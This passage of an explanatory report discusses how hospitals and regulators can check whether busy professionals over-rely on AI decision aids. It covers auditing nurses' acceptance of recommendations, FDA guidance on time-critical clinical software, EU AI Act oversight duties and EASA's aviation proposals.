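For each recommendation, the log should show the advice, what the nurse opened before she responded, what she did and how many other tasks were waiting. It also has to show whether the advice was right, which is the hardest thing to find out. If a nurse accepts a wrong recommendation and the patient recovers anyway, nobody may learn of the error. The hospital should have a doctor review a random sample of the recommendations that nurses accepted.

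Incident reports cannot replace this review. They cover only errors that someone noticed, mostly ones that did harm. Ten reports of missed sepsis could mean that the aid made ten wrong recommendations and nurses accepted them all, or that it made five hundred and nurses caught nearly all of them.

A hospital cannot easily use its logs to separate the effect of load from that of case difficulty, because busy hours may bring sicker patients, about whom both the aid and the nurse are more often wrong. Comparing similar patients at busy and quiet times helps, but only an experiment can change the load and keep the patients the same. The hospital can still use its logs to see whether nurses check less than they did in the first month and whether an update has changed the aid's error rate. If either has happened, it should repeat the test.

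### Medical rules in the United States

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats urgency as a reason to regulate an aid. Under a 2016 law, software that advises health professionals is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendation. In guidance last revised on 29 January 2026, FDA says that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails this criterion because the professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis.

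Urgency alone can change how FDA treats a program. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules against software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from factors such as smoking and blood pressure. If the same software predicts an event within the next 24 hours, it remains a regulated device. Two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), also list alarms for stroke and sepsis as devices in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, so the hospital's new aid would probably be one.

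FDA says that automation bias increases in urgent situations, and it cites one 2004 conference paper for its account of automation bias. Experiments on deadlines only partly support the claim about urgency. In the alien medicine puzzles, people followed more bad advice under time pressure when the advice came first, but other experiments found no such effect. FDA's regulatory conclusion is better supported than its psychological claim, because a doctor without enough time cannot review the basis for a recommendation, whether or not she is biased.

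FDA's guidance is weaker on workload. In its examples of exempt software, FDA expects the professional to have enough time when the use is not time-critical. But a doctor with thirty routine recommendations to approve in a morning may have less time for each than a colleague with one urgent case. FDA does advise developers to avoid information overload by showing the most relevant information first.

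FDA says only that developers may "in some cases" need usability tests to find out whether their software meets the fourth criterion. FDA does not ask them to test with busy users, and its guidance is not binding. Software that counts as a device must also meet other requirements, which the guidance does not cover and which may include tests with users. A hospital can ask the developer whether the people in any such test had other work to do at the same time.

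### European rules on AI and aviation

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a legal category for uses that could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. According to slides on the website of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the people who oversee such a system must be able to stay aware of a tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the Act calls automation bias.

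Article 14 does not require developers to show that busy overseers can resist the tendency to over-rely on an aid. Merely being aware of that tendency would not help the network analyst with two hundred alerts an hour, who already distrusts her aid. Article 9 requires developers to test high-risk systems but does not specify testing under heavy workload.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

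In response to the Act, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for aviation, numbered NPA 2025-07. The trade publication AIN reports in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) that the proposal covers human factors as well as technical assurance and ethics. Because it is still a proposal, it does not yet oblige anyone to test an aid under load. EASA says on its page introducing the proposal that it expects the new rules to maintain the current level of safety, but the page does not mention workload or automation bias.

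EASA sorts AI systems by how much they leave to people. Level 1 systems help people gather information, analyse it or decide, and so include most decision aids. Level 2 systems act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems act with little or no real-time human intervention. EASA published guidance on the first two levels in 2024, and in 2026 it invited comments on proposals that add the third. At Level 3, the person responsible may be elsewhere or not present at all. A test would then have to show whether someone who has not been following the system can take over in time, which is harder than checking a recommendation.
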